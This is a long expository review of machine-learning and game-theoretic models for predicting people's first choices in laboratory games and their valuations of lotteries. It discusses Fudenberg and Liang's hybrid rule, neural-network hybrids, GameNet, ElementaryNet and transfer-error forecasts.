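If people use different rules of thumb in different games, no single theory will predict well in all of them. A forecaster needs a way to choose a theory for a new game from its payoffs alone. Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, trained an algorithm to make this choice. Before that, they used algorithms to find games that a leading theory predicts badly and to design new games in which it was likely to fail.

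### The laboratory games

Fudenberg and Liang studied only games in which two players have three actions each, and they predicted only the most common choice in each game. Accuracy is the share of games predicted correctly, so random guessing scores 33%. The most common choice is a simpler target than the full distribution of choices, but a correct prediction counts the same whether 40% or 90% of people made that choice.

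The first data set contained 6,887 choices in 86 games from six experiments, taken from the pool that Wright and Leyton-Brown had assembled. All 86 games are symmetric, meaning they look the same from either player's side.

The level-1 rule predicts that everyone picks the action with the highest average payoff against an opponent who chooses at random. It ignores the other player's payoffs, yet it was right in 62 games (72%), while a random pick among the actions that belong to an equilibrium was right in 42%. The cognitive hierarchy model did not improve on the level-1 rule. Every tau up to 1.25 fitted equally well, because with any of those values the model predicts the level-1 action. The usual guess of 1.5 lies outside that range.

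Fudenberg and Liang then tried decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions and attach a prediction to each end point. They grew many trees on resampled versions of the data and took a majority vote, a method called bagging. The trees' inputs were properties of each action, such as whether it

- belongs to an equilibrium;
- is the choice of a level-1 player, a level-2 player and so on;
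- can lead to the highest possible payoff;
- has the best worst case;
- can lead to the highest joint payoff.

The bagged trees reached 77% on held-out games. Most of their inputs come straight from game theory, so the trees still rely partly on theory, even though Fudenberg and Liang call such rules atheoretical.

### One parameter from fourteen games

The gain of five percentage points amounts to only about four games. The trees were useful because they correctly predicted 14 games that the level-1 rule did not. Fudenberg and Liang examined these games by hand and found that in each one, the most common choice had an average payoff almost as high as the level-1 action's, and its payoffs varied less.

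They therefore added one parameter, alpha (α), to the level-1 rule. The new model, level-1(α), predicts the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = [u(a, b₁)^α + u(a, b₂)^α + u(a, b₃)^α] / 3

where u(a, b) is the payoff from a when the opponent chooses b. With an alpha of 1, this is the ordinary level-1 rule. Below 1, each additional unit of payoff counts for less than the one before, so the model favours steady payoffs over variable ones, as a risk-averse person would. The estimate from the laboratory games was 0.625.

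The next table applies the model to one of the 14 games, using the choice frequencies that Fudenberg and Liang printed in a draft. It shows the row player's payoffs.

| Action | If opponent picks a1 | If a2 | If a3 | Average payoff | V with α = 0.625 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 45 | 50 | 21 | 38.7 | 9.68 | 81% |
| a2 | 41 | 0 | 40 | 27.0 | 6.74 | 6% |
| a3 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 46.7 | 9.27 | 13% |

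The ordinary rule predicts a3 because that action has a possible payoff of 100. With an alpha of 0.625, the 100 counts for less and the prediction changes to a1, which four-fifths of the subjects chose.

Level-1(α) was right in 79% of the laboratory games, so a model with a single parameter did at least as well as the trees. Fudenberg and Liang point out that risk aversion is not the only possible explanation, because such strong caution over small sums is hard to reconcile with standard theory. In the game above, a1 also has the best worst case and pays the most if both players choose it. Wright and Leyton-Brown included both criteria among the rules for their level-0 players. The fitted alpha also doesn't correct the prediction in all 14 games. In the game the article uses to illustrate the pattern, the popular action pays 47, 51 or 28 and the level-1 action pays 43, 91 or 11, and the prediction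 changes only when alpha falls below about 0.46.

Cross-validation guards against a poorly estimated alpha, but Fudenberg and Liang thought of adding alpha after looking at the same 86 games. They therefore needed new games to test the idea.

### Random games

Fudenberg and Liang generated 200 games with payoffs drawn at random from 10, 20 and so on up to 90. They recruited 550 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played 15 of the games and earned a bonus of 10 to 90 cents based on one of them.

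Both versions of the level-1 rule did better than in the laboratory games. The ordinary rule was right in 87% of the random games, and level-1(α), with α re-estimated at 0.41, was right in 92%. The trees were right in 86%. They could have reproduced the level-1 rule exactly, since the level-1 action was among their inputs, but their flexibility made them slightly less accurate.

The improvement might have come from the people rather than the games, if online workers think less about their opponents than students do. To check, Fudenberg and Liang had Mechanical Turk workers play the laboratory games. The level-1 rule was right in 68% of them, close to the original 72%, so most of the difference came from the games. Games with random payoffs tend to be simpler. They more often contain an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and they less often have three or more equilibria.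 Level-1 predictions are weakest in strategically interesting games, which are the kind experimenters set out to design.

### Games designed to defeat the theory

Random games rarely expose the theory's failures, so Fudenberg and Liang searched for games that would. They trained a new set of trees on the laboratory and random games to predict how often people choose the level-1(α) action, with alpha fixed at 0.625. They then generated 200 symmetric games with payoffs drawn from the laboratory games. They replaced every game in which the trees predicted that more than half of players would choose that action, and repeated this until none were left. Forty Mechanical Turk workers played each of the final 200 games.

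The next table shows one of the resulting games. It lists only the row player's payoffs, because the game is symmetric and the other player faces the same ones.

| Action | If opponent picks a1 | If a2 | If a3 | Average payoff | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 90 | 30 | 45 | 55.0 | 72% |
| a2 | 80 | 55 | 37 | 57.3 | 28% |
| a3 | 30 | 5 | 70 | 35.0 | 0% |

Action a2 has the highest average payoff, and its payoffs vary less than those of a1, so a risk-averse player has even more reason to choose it. But most people chose a1. If both players choose a1, they reach an equilibrium that pays 90 each, compared with 55 each and 70 each in the other two equilibria.

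This kind of equilibrium is called Pareto-dominant, meaning no other equilibrium is better for either player. The trees trained on the new games were too complicated to interpret, but a tree limited to two questions in effect predicted the Pareto-dominant equilibrium if there was one. Fudenberg and Liang made this a separate rule, which guesses at random when no such equilibrium exists. The table gives the percentage of games each forecast got right.

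| Forecast | Laboratory (86) | Random (200) | Algorithmic (200) | All (486) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Any equilibrium action | 42 | 57 | 43 | 49 |
| Pareto-dominant equilibrium | 38 | 55 | 65 | 56 |
| Level-1 | 72 | 87 | 36 | 63 |
| Level-1(α) | 79 | 92 | 38 | 68 |
| Bagged trees | 77 | 86 | 73 | 74 |

In the algorithmic games, neither the ordinary level-1 rule nor level-1(α) did much better than guessing (one table in the article lists level-1(α) at 41% instead of 38%). The Pareto-dominant rule, which was nearly useless in the laboratory games, did much better than both. Pareto-dominant equilibria were less common in the algorithmic games (59%) than in the random games (70%), so their frequency doesn't explain the rule's improvement.

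### Choosing a theory for each game

Level-1(α) and the Pareto-dominant rule mostly fail in different games. Of the 486 games, both were right in 155, only level-1(α) in 175, only the Pareto-dominant rule in 115, and neither in 41. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would be right in 92% of games.

The hybrid model uses a game's payoffs to choose between the theories. For each theory, Fudenberg and Liang trained a tree that estimates, from features of the game, the probability that the theory's prediction is correct. In a new game, the hybrid uses the theory with the higher estimate. Together, the two trees reduce to a short set of conditions that depend on whether the game has what can be called a good rival equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, both players choose the same action, that action is not the level-1 action, and the joint payoff is at least 75% of the highest possible.

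| Type of game | Games | Theory used | Level-1(α) right | Pareto-dominant rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good rival; level-1 action not in a Pareto-dominant equilibrium | 196 | Level-1(α) | 80% | 29% |
| No good rival; level-1 action in a Pareto-dominant equilibrium | 114 | Pareto-dominant | 89% | 94% |
| Good rival; no outcome is best for both players | 60 | Level-1(α) | 73% | 40% |
| Good rival; one outcome is best for both players | 116 | Pareto-dominant | 22% | 72% |

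The hybrid was right in 79% of all games, 11 percentage points more than level-1(α) alone. Almost all of this gain comes from the 116 games in the last row, where one outcome gives both players their highest payoff. A cruder rule, which uses the Pareto-dominant equilibrium whenever one exists and level-1(α) otherwise, was right in 72%. The hybrid also did best when Fudenberg and Liang tested predictions of each individual choice instead of the most common choice in each game. It predicted 59% of choices correctly, and any rule that predicts one action per game could have got at most 64.5% right.

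Much of the hybrid's accuracy is due to theory, which supplies both candidate predictions, while the data only help to choose between them. However, the hybrid does only slightly better than more flexible methods. A neural network with the same kind of inputs scored 77%, which is within the margin of error of the hybrid's score.

The size of the gain also depends on the mix of games. The hybrid scored 82% in the laboratory games, against 79% for level-1(α), and brought no improvement in the random games. A forecaster who used level-1(α) for every laboratory and random game and the Pareto-dominant rule for every algorithmic game would also have been right about 79% of the time. The hybrid matched this without any information about where a game came from, which is impressive. But the overall gain is large mainly because 200 of the 486 games were included to make level-1(α) fail. Fudenberg and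 Liang acknowledge that the ranking of models depends on the games, and that it is hard to say which mix matters most for economics.

### Human forecasters

In an April 2019 draft, Fudenberg and Liang also compared the models with people's guesses, but the published article omits this comparison. They paid Mechanical Turk workers ten cents for each correct guess of a game's most common choice, and collected 40 guesses per game. The workers' most popular guess was right in about 77% of games, close to the hybrid's 79%. The workers' guess beat the hybrid in the random games and did about as well in the other two collections.

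The workers' predictions and the players' choices had different distributions in at least some games, so the workers were not simply reporting what they would do themselves. Combining the crowd's forecast with the Pareto-dominant rule gave 78%, no better than the original hybrid. The crowd was right and both theories wrong in only 19 games. In one of them, most players chose an action that could pay both players 93. The Pareto-dominant rule made no prediction there, because two other equilibria paid one player 100 and the other 33.

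A crowd of untrained people, with no data on how anyone had played, therefore predicted play about as well as the best model. But the crowd has to make new predictions for every game, whereas the hybrid needs only the payoffs.

### New games of the same kind and of a different kind

Most of these tests used new games from collections that had also supplied training games. Within each collection, Fudenberg and Liang fitted the models on nine-tenths of the games and tested them on the rest. The hybrid scored 79% on a pool of all three collections, each of which supplied training games.

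The ordinary level-1 rule has no parameters to fit, so its scores of 72%, 87% and 36% do show how an unchanged theory fares in different kinds of game. The trees that selected the algorithmic games were trained on the laboratory and random games, and they correctly forecast out of domain that level-1(α) would do badly in the games they selected. It is less certain how much of the drop the selection caused, because Fudenberg and Liang didn't collect choices in similar symmetric games that the trees had not filtered.

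Fudenberg and Liang never tested the rule for choosing between theories on a collection of games that was missing from its training data. There is reason to doubt that it would carry over unchanged. When they built the rule from the laboratory games alone, its conditions were different, and included whether one action's total payoff is well above the others'. A forecaster with only the older experiments would have used that version to predict play in the new games.

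In her 2025 review, Liang presents the work as an example of deliberately breaking a theory to improve it. Mullainathan and Rambachan have since done something similar with expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk. With their procedure, they rediscovered known violations such as the Allais paradox and found new ones, which they confirmed with experimental subjects. Liang stresses that people still have to turn an algorithm's successes into a theory, as she and Fudenberg did when they read through the 14 games. She considers it an open question whether language models could do this.

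Liang also writes that the level-1 model with risk aversion has continued to predict well in new games, including those of Külpmann and Kuzmics. That is true of the random games but not of the algorithmic ones. Külpmann and Kuzmics's out-of-domain test is stricter than the test on random games, but Nash equilibrium with risk aversion also predicted well in it. Their test therefore supports risk aversion more clearly than it supports level-1 reasoning.

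The general idea is more stable than the value of alpha, which was 0.625 in the laboratory games and 0.41 in the random ones. For the algorithmic games, the article gives 0.05 and the April 2019 drafts give 0.97, which suggests that those data hardly constrain it. In a 2018 version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang dealt with unstable parameters more directly. They used the training games to predict how a model's parameters vary from game to game, which also improved their forecasts.

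## Neural networks that set a theory's parameters for each game

A forecaster can keep one theory and let its parameters vary from game to game, rather than choosing between theories as Fudenberg and Liang's decision trees do. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhu and colleagues used a neural network to set those parameters from a game's payoffs. Training the network requires far more games than the older experiments provide, so they first generated new ones.

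### The games

Each game had two players with two actions each, and the payoffs were whole numbers from 1 to 50. Zhu and colleagues discarded every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. They also removed some games with a dominant action (one that is best whatever the other player does), because these would otherwise have made up most of the collection. They kept 1,208 games and counted each one twice, once from each player's side, for a total of 2,416.

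They recruited 4,900 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 4,673 of them completed the experiment. Each person played 20 games, against a new opponent every time and without feedback until the end. A point was worth one cent, and one randomly chosen game determined the bonus. The experiment produced 93,460 choices, or about 39 per game. The aim was to predict the share of people who chose each action.

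### One game, several levels of noise

The underlying theory combines the level-k model, noisy choice and risk aversion. The player chooses between actions A and B, and the opponent between C and D. The probability of choosing A follows the logit formula:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η_self · [EU(A) − EU(B)]))

Here η (eta) is the precision parameter that earlier sections called lambda, so a high value means little noise. EU is expected utility:

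EU(A) = p(C) · U(x_AC) + p(D) · U(x_AD)

where x_AC is the player's payoff from A when the opponent chooses C, and p(C) is the player's belief that the opponent will choose C. The utility function U(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α makes each extra point count for less than the one before. A higher α means more risk aversion, whereas in Fudenberg and Liang's formula a higher alpha means less.

A level-1 player assumes C and D are equally likely, while a level-2 player calculates p(C) by applying the logit formula to the payoffs of a level-1 opponent. That calculation uses a second precision parameter, η_other, which reflects how noisy the player thinks the opponent is.

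Zhu and colleagues show the following game as an example of what participants saw. The player's own payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Opponent chooses C | Opponent chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

Without risk aversion, a level-1 opponent expects 11 points from C and 4.5 from D, a difference of 6.5. The level-2 player therefore believes the opponent will choose C with probability p(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−6.5 · η_other)). B is worth 17 points more than A if the opponent chooses C and 15 points less if the opponent chooses D, so its expected advantage is 32 · p(C) − 15. The next table gives the results for a few precisions, chosen only for illustration.

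| η_other | Believed chance of C | Expected advantage of B | Share choosing B if η_self = 0.05 | Share choosing B if η_self = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 51% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 6.0 | 57% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 15.8 | 69% | over 99.9% |

An η_other of zero means that the opponent chooses at random, so the first row also describes a level-1 player. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the player chooses B with certainty. The level-k theory can predict anything from an even split to near-unanimity, depending on the two precisions. Risk aversion also affects the prediction, because B's payoffs vary more than A's. With an α of 0.05, a level-1 player slightly prefers A.

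In the conventional version of the theory, each parameter has one value for all games. In the hybrid version, a neural network with three hidden layers of 300 units takes the game's eight payoffs and produces an η_self for that game. Training adjusts the network until the logit formula's output comes close to the observed shares, without any direct data on how noisy the players were. A second network can set η_other in the same way, and a third can set the proportions of players at levels 0 to 3.

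### What the networks added

Zhu and colleagues tested every model on games left out of the fitting and measured each model's completeness relative to a network without any theory. The mean squared errors below, and the two models in which a network sets only one of two separate precisions, come from the supplement to the 2024 version of their paper.

| Model | Set by a network for each game | Completeness | Mean squared error |
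|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | nothing | 22% | 0.1625 |
| Level 1 | nothing | 82% | 0.0218 |
| Level 2, separate η_other | nothing | 86% | 0.0182 |
| Level 2, separate η_other | η_other | 74% | 0.0291 |
| Level 2, same η for both players | η | 87% | 0.0178 |
| Level 1 | η_self | 91% | 0.0145 |
| Level 2, separate η_other | η_self | 94% | 0.0125 |
| Level 2, separate η_other | η_self and η_other | 96% | 0.0109 |
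| Mixture of levels 0 to 3 | both, and the mixture | 97% | 0.0096 |
| Network without theory | everything | 100% | 0.0073 |

All the models between the first row and the last include noise and risk aversion. With a few fixed parameters, the theory reaches 82% to 86%. Letting the networks set both precisions adds ten percentage points to the level-2 model, and most of that gain comes from letting a network set the player's own noise. When a network sets only the belief about the opponent's noise, predictions are worse than with fixed values. The network could have matched the fixed value by giving the same output for every game, so the drop is probably due to overfitting or a failure in training.

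The completeness figure for Nash equilibrium overstates how well it predicts, because the 2024 version bases it on R² alone, while the figures for the other models average a measure based on R² with one based on mean squared error. R² can be high even when predictions are far too extreme, as long as they rise and fall with the observed shares. The mean squared error of equilibrium is almost twice the 0.0875 that comes from guessing 50% every time. On the other hand, Zhu and colleagues excluded the games with only mixed equilibria, in which earlier experiments found that equilibrium predicts best. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) also reports a correlation of 0.62 between equilibrium and human choices in this dataset, which implies an R² of 0.38 instead of the 0.22 in the 2024 supplement. The two teams may have handled games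 with several equilibria differently.

How much the theory contributes to the hybrids' success differs between hybrids. As long as the precision is positive, the logit formula predicts that more than half of people will choose the action with the higher expected utility. In the level-1 hybrid, the theory therefore determines which action is predicted to be the majority choice, and the network determines only the size of the majority. Adjusting that size alone raises completeness from 82% to 91%.

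The 96% model is less constrained. In games where level-1 and level-2 reasoning favour different actions, its second network can shift the belief about the opponent enough to make either action the better choice. The theory still rules out some predictions. In the example game without risk aversion, B is better for every belief from 50% to 100%, so no pair of positive precisions can make the model predict a majority for A.

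None of the hybrids beats the network without theory. With this many games from one source, a black-box algorithm doesn't need the theory to predict accurately, and the advantage of the hybrids is that their parameters have a meaning. On average, η_self is 9.28 and η_other is 1.09, which implies that people act as if their opponents were much noisier than they are themselves. (These averages apply to utilities after the adjustment for risk aversion, so they are not comparable with the values in the worked example.)

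The network also falls slightly short of the best possible accuracy. With about 39 people per game, chance variation in the observed shares alone causes a mean squared error of roughly 0.004. If that is taken as the minimum possible error, the best hybrid would achieve about 94% and the network about 96%.

### An index of complexity

To find out why some games are noisier than others, Zhu and colleagues compiled 18 features of the payoffs and used them to predict the noise level that the network had assigned to each game. They used LASSO regression, which sets the weights of uninformative features to zero. Seven features kept nonzero weights, and their weighted sum is the complexity index.

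| Feature, on a standardised scale | Weight |
|---|---|
| Own highest payoff minus the opponent's highest payoff | +0.85 |
| Some equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff | −0.80 |
| Variance of own payoffs within each action | +0.40 |
| Steps of reasoning before best responses settle down | +0.38 |
| Own highest payoff | +0.30 |
| Excess dissimilarity of own two actions | +0.28 |
| Distance from a symmetric game | −0.09 |

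Excess dissimilarity measures how much the two actions' advantages in different columns offset each other. It is the sum of half the absolute payoff difference in each column, minus the difference between the actions' average payoffs. In the example game this is 8.5 + 7.5 − 1 = 15. It would be zero if one action were at least as good as the other in both columns.

Several of the weights fit the idea of difficulty. A game is easier if one outcome is best for everyone, and harder if it takes more steps to work out. The payoff-size features are more ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues expected a high maximum payoff to make a game easier, but in the fitted model it makes the game harder. A high maximum payoff also raises the feature with the largest weight. This may partly reflect how people respond to larger payoffs. If they respond to a 20-point difference less than twice as strongly as to a 10-point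 difference, the fitted precision has to fall as payoffs grow, even in games that are no harder to think through.

The index explains 33% of the variation in the network's estimates of the players' own noise. A similar regression for η_other explains only 2%. The index therefore leaves out most of what the networks learned, and the 96% comes from a model that is still partly a black box.

### Five hundred new games

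In April 2024, Zhu and colleagues ran a preregistered follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants. After each choice, participants rated how certain they were that it was their best decision. In games with a higher complexity index, they took longer to choose (a correlation of 0.23, versus 0.21 in the main experiment) and were less certain (0.24).

The index accounts for only 5% or 6% of the differences between games in response time and in reported uncertainty. Both are rough measures of difficulty, so the result supports the index but doesn't show that it captures most of what makes a game hard. The follow-up also tested a more direct prediction about choices, that people respond less strongly to a given difference in expected utility in complex games. They did so again in the new games.

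The prediction models, fitted only to the main experiment, also did well on the new data. In the follow-up games, the fixed level-1 model had a mean squared error of 0.0203 and the fixed level-2 model had 0.0160. The level-2 model with both precisions set by networks had 0.0102, and the mixture model had 0.0081. These errors are slightly lower than in the main experiment, so the advantage of the hybrids doesn't depend on having seen the same people. Their comparison with the network without theory is less certain, because that network's listed error of 0.0073 and its standard error exactly match the main experiment's figures and may have been copied by mistake.

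The games and the people were new, but the prediction was still in-domain. The same generator produced the games in similar proportions, the participants came from the same platform under the same entry rules, and the screens and stakes were the same. All the games were two-by-two, with positive payoffs and a pure-strategy equilibrium. A network that takes exactly eight payoffs can't make a prediction for a game with three actions per player.

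### The index in other games

Data now exist on some of the games that Zhu and colleagues left out. In *Understanding Human Behavior via Similarity*, Camilo Moore, Germano and Nagel (2026) had every subject play all 78 two-by-two games in which each player's payoffs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Counting the two roles separately gives 144 games, and 18 of these have no pure-strategy equilibrium. In such games the best responses cycle, as in matching pennies, so the prediction depends heavily on how many steps people reason.

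Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, used 64,944 human choices from this experiment as a comparison for language models. They found that the fitted complexity index "does not transfer" to these games, because some of its inputs, such as the variance of payoffs across the whole game, never change. They replaced it with an unweighted average of four features:

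- how many rounds it takes to eliminate dominated actions;
- whether the game lacks a unique pure-strategy equilibrium;
- whether the players prefer different equilibria;
- how far the players' interests conflict overall.

They also defined a standard action for each game, which is the dominant action if there is one and otherwise usually the equilibrium action. People chose this action less often in more complex games (correlation −0.44).

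This looks like stronger support than the original correlations, but Ferraz and colleagues point out that payoffs in complex games also tend to favour the standard action less strongly. When they held this incentive constant, a clear decline remained for only one of the language models. People may therefore depart from the standard action in complex games because they have less to gain from it, rather than because it is harder to find. The objection applies less to Zhu and colleagues' original index, since they estimated noise after accounting for the difference in expected utility. But the general claim about complexity still has no independent confirmation outside their own generator.

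The new version of the index is also a different measure, because it drops the original weights and some of the original features. Ferraz and colleagues tested only the index and didn't use the human data to test the hybrid models. Shapira and colleagues used Zhu and colleagues' dataset to test language models. It is still unknown how well the hybrids would predict play in games without a pure-strategy equilibrium.

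### Theory in the structure of the network

Theory can also shape the network's design. In *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) introduced GameNet, a network trained on nine of the older experiments. When they tried ordinary networks on games of a single size, these often overfitted. Shuffling the order of the actions during training helped a great deal, because the order shouldn't matter. They then built that assumption into GameNet.

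An ordinary network gives each payoff its own weight. GameNet gives one weight to a whole payoff table. Each hidden unit produces a new table of the same size from the tables in the layer below:

H = φ(w₁·H₁ + w₂·H₂ + … + b)

where H₁, H₂ and so on are those tables, the w's are single numbers, b is a constant, and φ is a simple non-linear function applied to every cell. The first layer takes the two players' payoff tables. Since no weight belongs to a particular row or column, relabelling the actions only relabels the prediction, and the same network can accept a game of any size.

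A unit of this kind can't compare one cell with another, so GameNet also has pooling units, which replace every cell with the largest value in its row or column. The *feature layers* built from these units output a probability for each action, which the model uses as its level-0 behaviour. *Action response layers* can then add steps of noisy best response, as in a cognitive hierarchy.

GameNet predicted held-out games clearly better than Wright and Leyton-Brown's model with its hand-made level-0 rules. This improvement was larger than the one from replacing random level-0 play with those rules. Surprisingly, GameNet predicted best with no steps of reasoning. Each added step improved the fit to the training games but worsened predictions for the held-out games. Hartford and colleagues concluded that GameNet predicts choices from payoffs in a substantially different way from earlier successful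 models.

### Keeping strategic reasoning out of level 0

There is another possible explanation, which is that the feature layers had learned to imitate strategic reasoning, so that further steps were redundant. d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, prove that they are able to. Their proof sets the network's weights so that it carries out the following calculation, shown here on the example game from above:

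1. Find the opponent's highest payoff in each column: 20 in C and 7 in D.
2. Mark the column with the higher of these, C, as the opponent's likely choice.
3. Keep the player's own payoffs in that column, 17 for A and 34 for B, and set the rest to zero.
4. Turn the results into choice probabilities, which strongly favour B.

This is a noisy best response to an opponent who goes for the highest possible payoff. It uses the opponent's payoffs to form a belief and the player's own payoffs to respond to it, which a level-0 player is not supposed to do. If the level-0 part of a model can represent strategic reasoning, the fitted share of level-0 players no longer measures how many people think about their opponents, and finding that extra steps don't help is not evidence against such reasoning.

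ElementaryNet prevents this by compressing the two payoffs in each cell into a single number before they reach the flexible part of the network. The number is a weighted sum, θ₁ × own payoff + θ₂ × opponent's payoff, with weights learned from the data. If both weights are 1, for instance, the two outcomes of action A in the example become 17 + 20 = 37 and 30 + 7 = 37. The rest of the network then receives the same input for both, although the first is much better for the opponent and the second much better for the player.

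A version with several weighted sums passes each one through its own network and averages the resulting probabilities. One network might take only the opponent's payoffs as input and another only the player's own, but neither can use the other's output. d'Eon and colleagues prove that no such combination can represent a noisy best response to an opponent who reliably favours an action that is better than the others by a wide enough margin. Level-0 behaviour can still include concern for fairness or for the players' total payoff, but strategic reasoning has to come from a separate cognitive hierarchy with noisy responses.

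The restriction did not measurably worsen predictions. In 366 games from 12 experiments, with 26,553 choices, ElementaryNet and GameNet were statistically indistinguishable when both fed into such a hierarchy, and both did far better than a two-parameter baseline, the same hierarchy with random level-0 play. Without the hierarchy, ElementaryNet did worse than that baseline. In an earlier version by d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), also titled *ElementaryNet*, GameNet without any added reasoning did about as well as a hierarchy with hand-made level-0 rules. The contrast suggests that GameNet's level-0 part did model strategic behaviour, which the proof shows only to be possible.

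When the level-0 part could use only the player's own payoffs, performance fell most of the way back to the baseline. Four fixed sums (own payoff, opponent's payoff, their total and their difference) did much better, but not as well as one learned sum. In the earlier version, fixed and learned sums did about equally well, so the smaller gap between them depends on details of the set-up.

With ElementaryNet as the level-0 model, the fitted hierarchy places more than 70% of people at level 0, compared with 33% when level-0 players choose at random. Zhu and colleagues explain similar departures from simple theory in nearly the opposite way. Their hybrids keep level-0 play random, and they conclude that people who do reason respond more noisily in some games than in others. Each account predicts well in its own collection of games, but neither team has tested both on the same data. d'Eon and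 colleagues suggest combining them, with ElementaryNet supplying level-0 behaviour and a second network setting the noise.

Unlike Zhu and colleagues' networks, GameNet and ElementaryNet can be applied to games of new sizes. But both teams split their data by game rather than by experiment, so the fitting data usually included other games from the same studies as the test games. The 2025 version of ElementaryNet also rescaled every game's payoffs to the same mean and variance. This avoids having to convert units between experiments, but it means the model can't learn whether people behave differently when more money is at stake.

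## Evidence from lotteries on when theory transfers better than flexible algorithms

The cleanest comparison of how well theories and black-box algorithms transfer across domains uses lotteries instead of games. A person valuing a lottery faces fixed prizes and stated probabilities and has no opponent to think about, so the results can't show whether steps of reasoning carry over from one game to another. But experimenters have asked people in dozens of subject pools to value lotteries, and established theories predict the answers, so researchers can measure transfer between many pairs of domains.

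*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses lottery data to compare how well economic theory and flexible algorithms transfer between domains. It also shows how to use the errors from transferring models between known domains to forecast the error in an unknown one.

### Transfer error

Each observation consists of a problem x and an outcome y. Here x is a lottery with two prizes, and y is its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person considers just as good as the lottery. The observations from domain d form a sample S_d. A researcher fits a model to the samples from one or more training domains, T, and obtains a prediction rule f_T. The average error of a rule f on a sample S with m observations is

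e(f, S) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

where ℓ is a loss such as the squared difference. The transfer error is e(f_T, S_d*), where the target domain d* supplied no data for fitting. Andrews and colleagues report its square root, which is in dollars.

Raw transfer errors are hard to compare across targets, because some lotteries have larger prizes and some groups of people disagree more about what a lottery is worth. Andrews and colleagues therefore also use two ratios:

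transfer deterioration = e(f_T, S_d*) / e(f_d*, S_d*)

transfer shortfall = e(f_T, S_d*) / (lowest error of any candidate model fitted to S_d*)

Suppose a theory fitted in Illinois misses by 6 dollars in California. If it would miss by 4 dollars after refitting in California, its deterioration is 6/4 = 1.5. If the best candidate model would miss by 3 dollars there, the theory's shortfall is 6/3 = 2. A poor theory can have a low deterioration because refitting doesn't help it, but its shortfall will still be high.

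### An example with four domains

Andrews and colleagues illustrate transfer with three tiny domains, each containing one lottery and one certainty equivalent. The next table adds a fourth.

| Domain | Lottery | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | $3 |
| 2 | 50% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | $4 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $20, otherwise $10 | $11 |
| 4 | 50% chance of $20, otherwise nothing | $7 |

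The theory in this example is expected utility with one parameter, ρ. For a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, it predicts a certainty equivalent of

[p · z₁^ρ + (1 − p) · z₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A ρ of 0.58 fits domain 1 exactly. It implies that a 50% chance of any prize is worth 30% of that prize, so the theory predicts $3 in domain 2 and $6 in domain 4. In domain 3 it predicts $10.87. The black-box algorithm is a decision tree, so after training on a single lottery it can only predict the same amount, $3, for every other lottery.

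The table below gives the errors in dollars for every pair of domains, with the theory's error first and the tree's second.

| Fitted in | Tested in 1 | Tested in 2 | Tested in 3 | Tested in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 / 1 | 0.1 / 8 | 1 / 4 |
| 2 | 1 / 1 | – | 0.1 / 7 | 1 / 3 |
| 3 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 7 | – | 3 / 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 / 4 | 0.5 / 3 | 0.1 / 4 | – |

Both models fit every training domain perfectly, so fit within a domain doesn't distinguish them. They also do equally well when transferred between domains 1 and 2, where the lottery is the same and only the people differ. The tree does worse whenever the lottery changes.

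The theory's 12 errors range from 0.1 to 3 and the tree's from 1 to 8. These ranges can serve as forecasts for a fifth domain. Five domains would give 20 errors, the largest of which would involve two of the domains. If the new domain is equally likely to be any of the five, there is a 60% chance that it isn't one of those two. The largest error is then already in the table, and no error involving the new domain can exceed it.

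Andrews and colleagues prove a general version that covers both ends of the range. With n known domains and r training domains, they compute the error for every possible choice of training and target domains. The forecast interval runs from the (1 − τ) quantile of these errors to the τ quantile. It contains the error in a new domain with a probability of at least

(2τ − 1) · (n − r) / (n + 1)

In the example, n is 4, r is 1 and τ is 1, so the guaranteed coverage is 60%. With 44 domains and a τ of 0.95, it is 86%. Collecting more data within each domain can reduce the errors, but only adding domains can raise the guaranteed coverage for a given τ and r.

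### When the new domain is unlike the old ones

The guarantee requires the domains to be exchangeable, which means that an analyst has no reason in advance to expect any one of them to differ from the rest, though they may turn out to be very different. The assumption fails if behaviour drifts over time, or if experimenters choose sites for reasons related to the result. Andrews and colleagues cite an energy-conservation programme whose experimental sites had this selection bias.

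Such selection is normal in game theory because experimenters design games to distinguish between theories. An interval calculated from Fudenberg and Liang's laboratory games would carry no guarantee for their algorithmic games. Drawing every game at random from a declared family, as a later test does, makes the assumption much safer.

If the target comes from a different source than the known domains, an analyst can correct for the difference with a likelihood ratio, ω(S). This is the probability of drawing a sample like S from the target's source, divided by the probability of drawing it from the known domains' source. The analyst then weights the errors for each known target domain in proportion to its ω, so the domains that look most like the new one count most.

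In practice an analyst rarely knows this ratio, but may be willing to assume that it lies between 1/Γ and Γ for some number Γ. The interval then has to use the worst weights within those limits, and the guarantee falls to

(2τ − 1) · (n − r) / (n + Γ²)

With 44 domains and a τ of 0.95, this is 81% if Γ is 2 and 56% if Γ is 5. The interval also becomes wider. An analyst who can't put a limit on the ratio has no guarantee, but can still check whether one model's upper bound stays below another's for every value of Γ.

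### Forty-four subject pools

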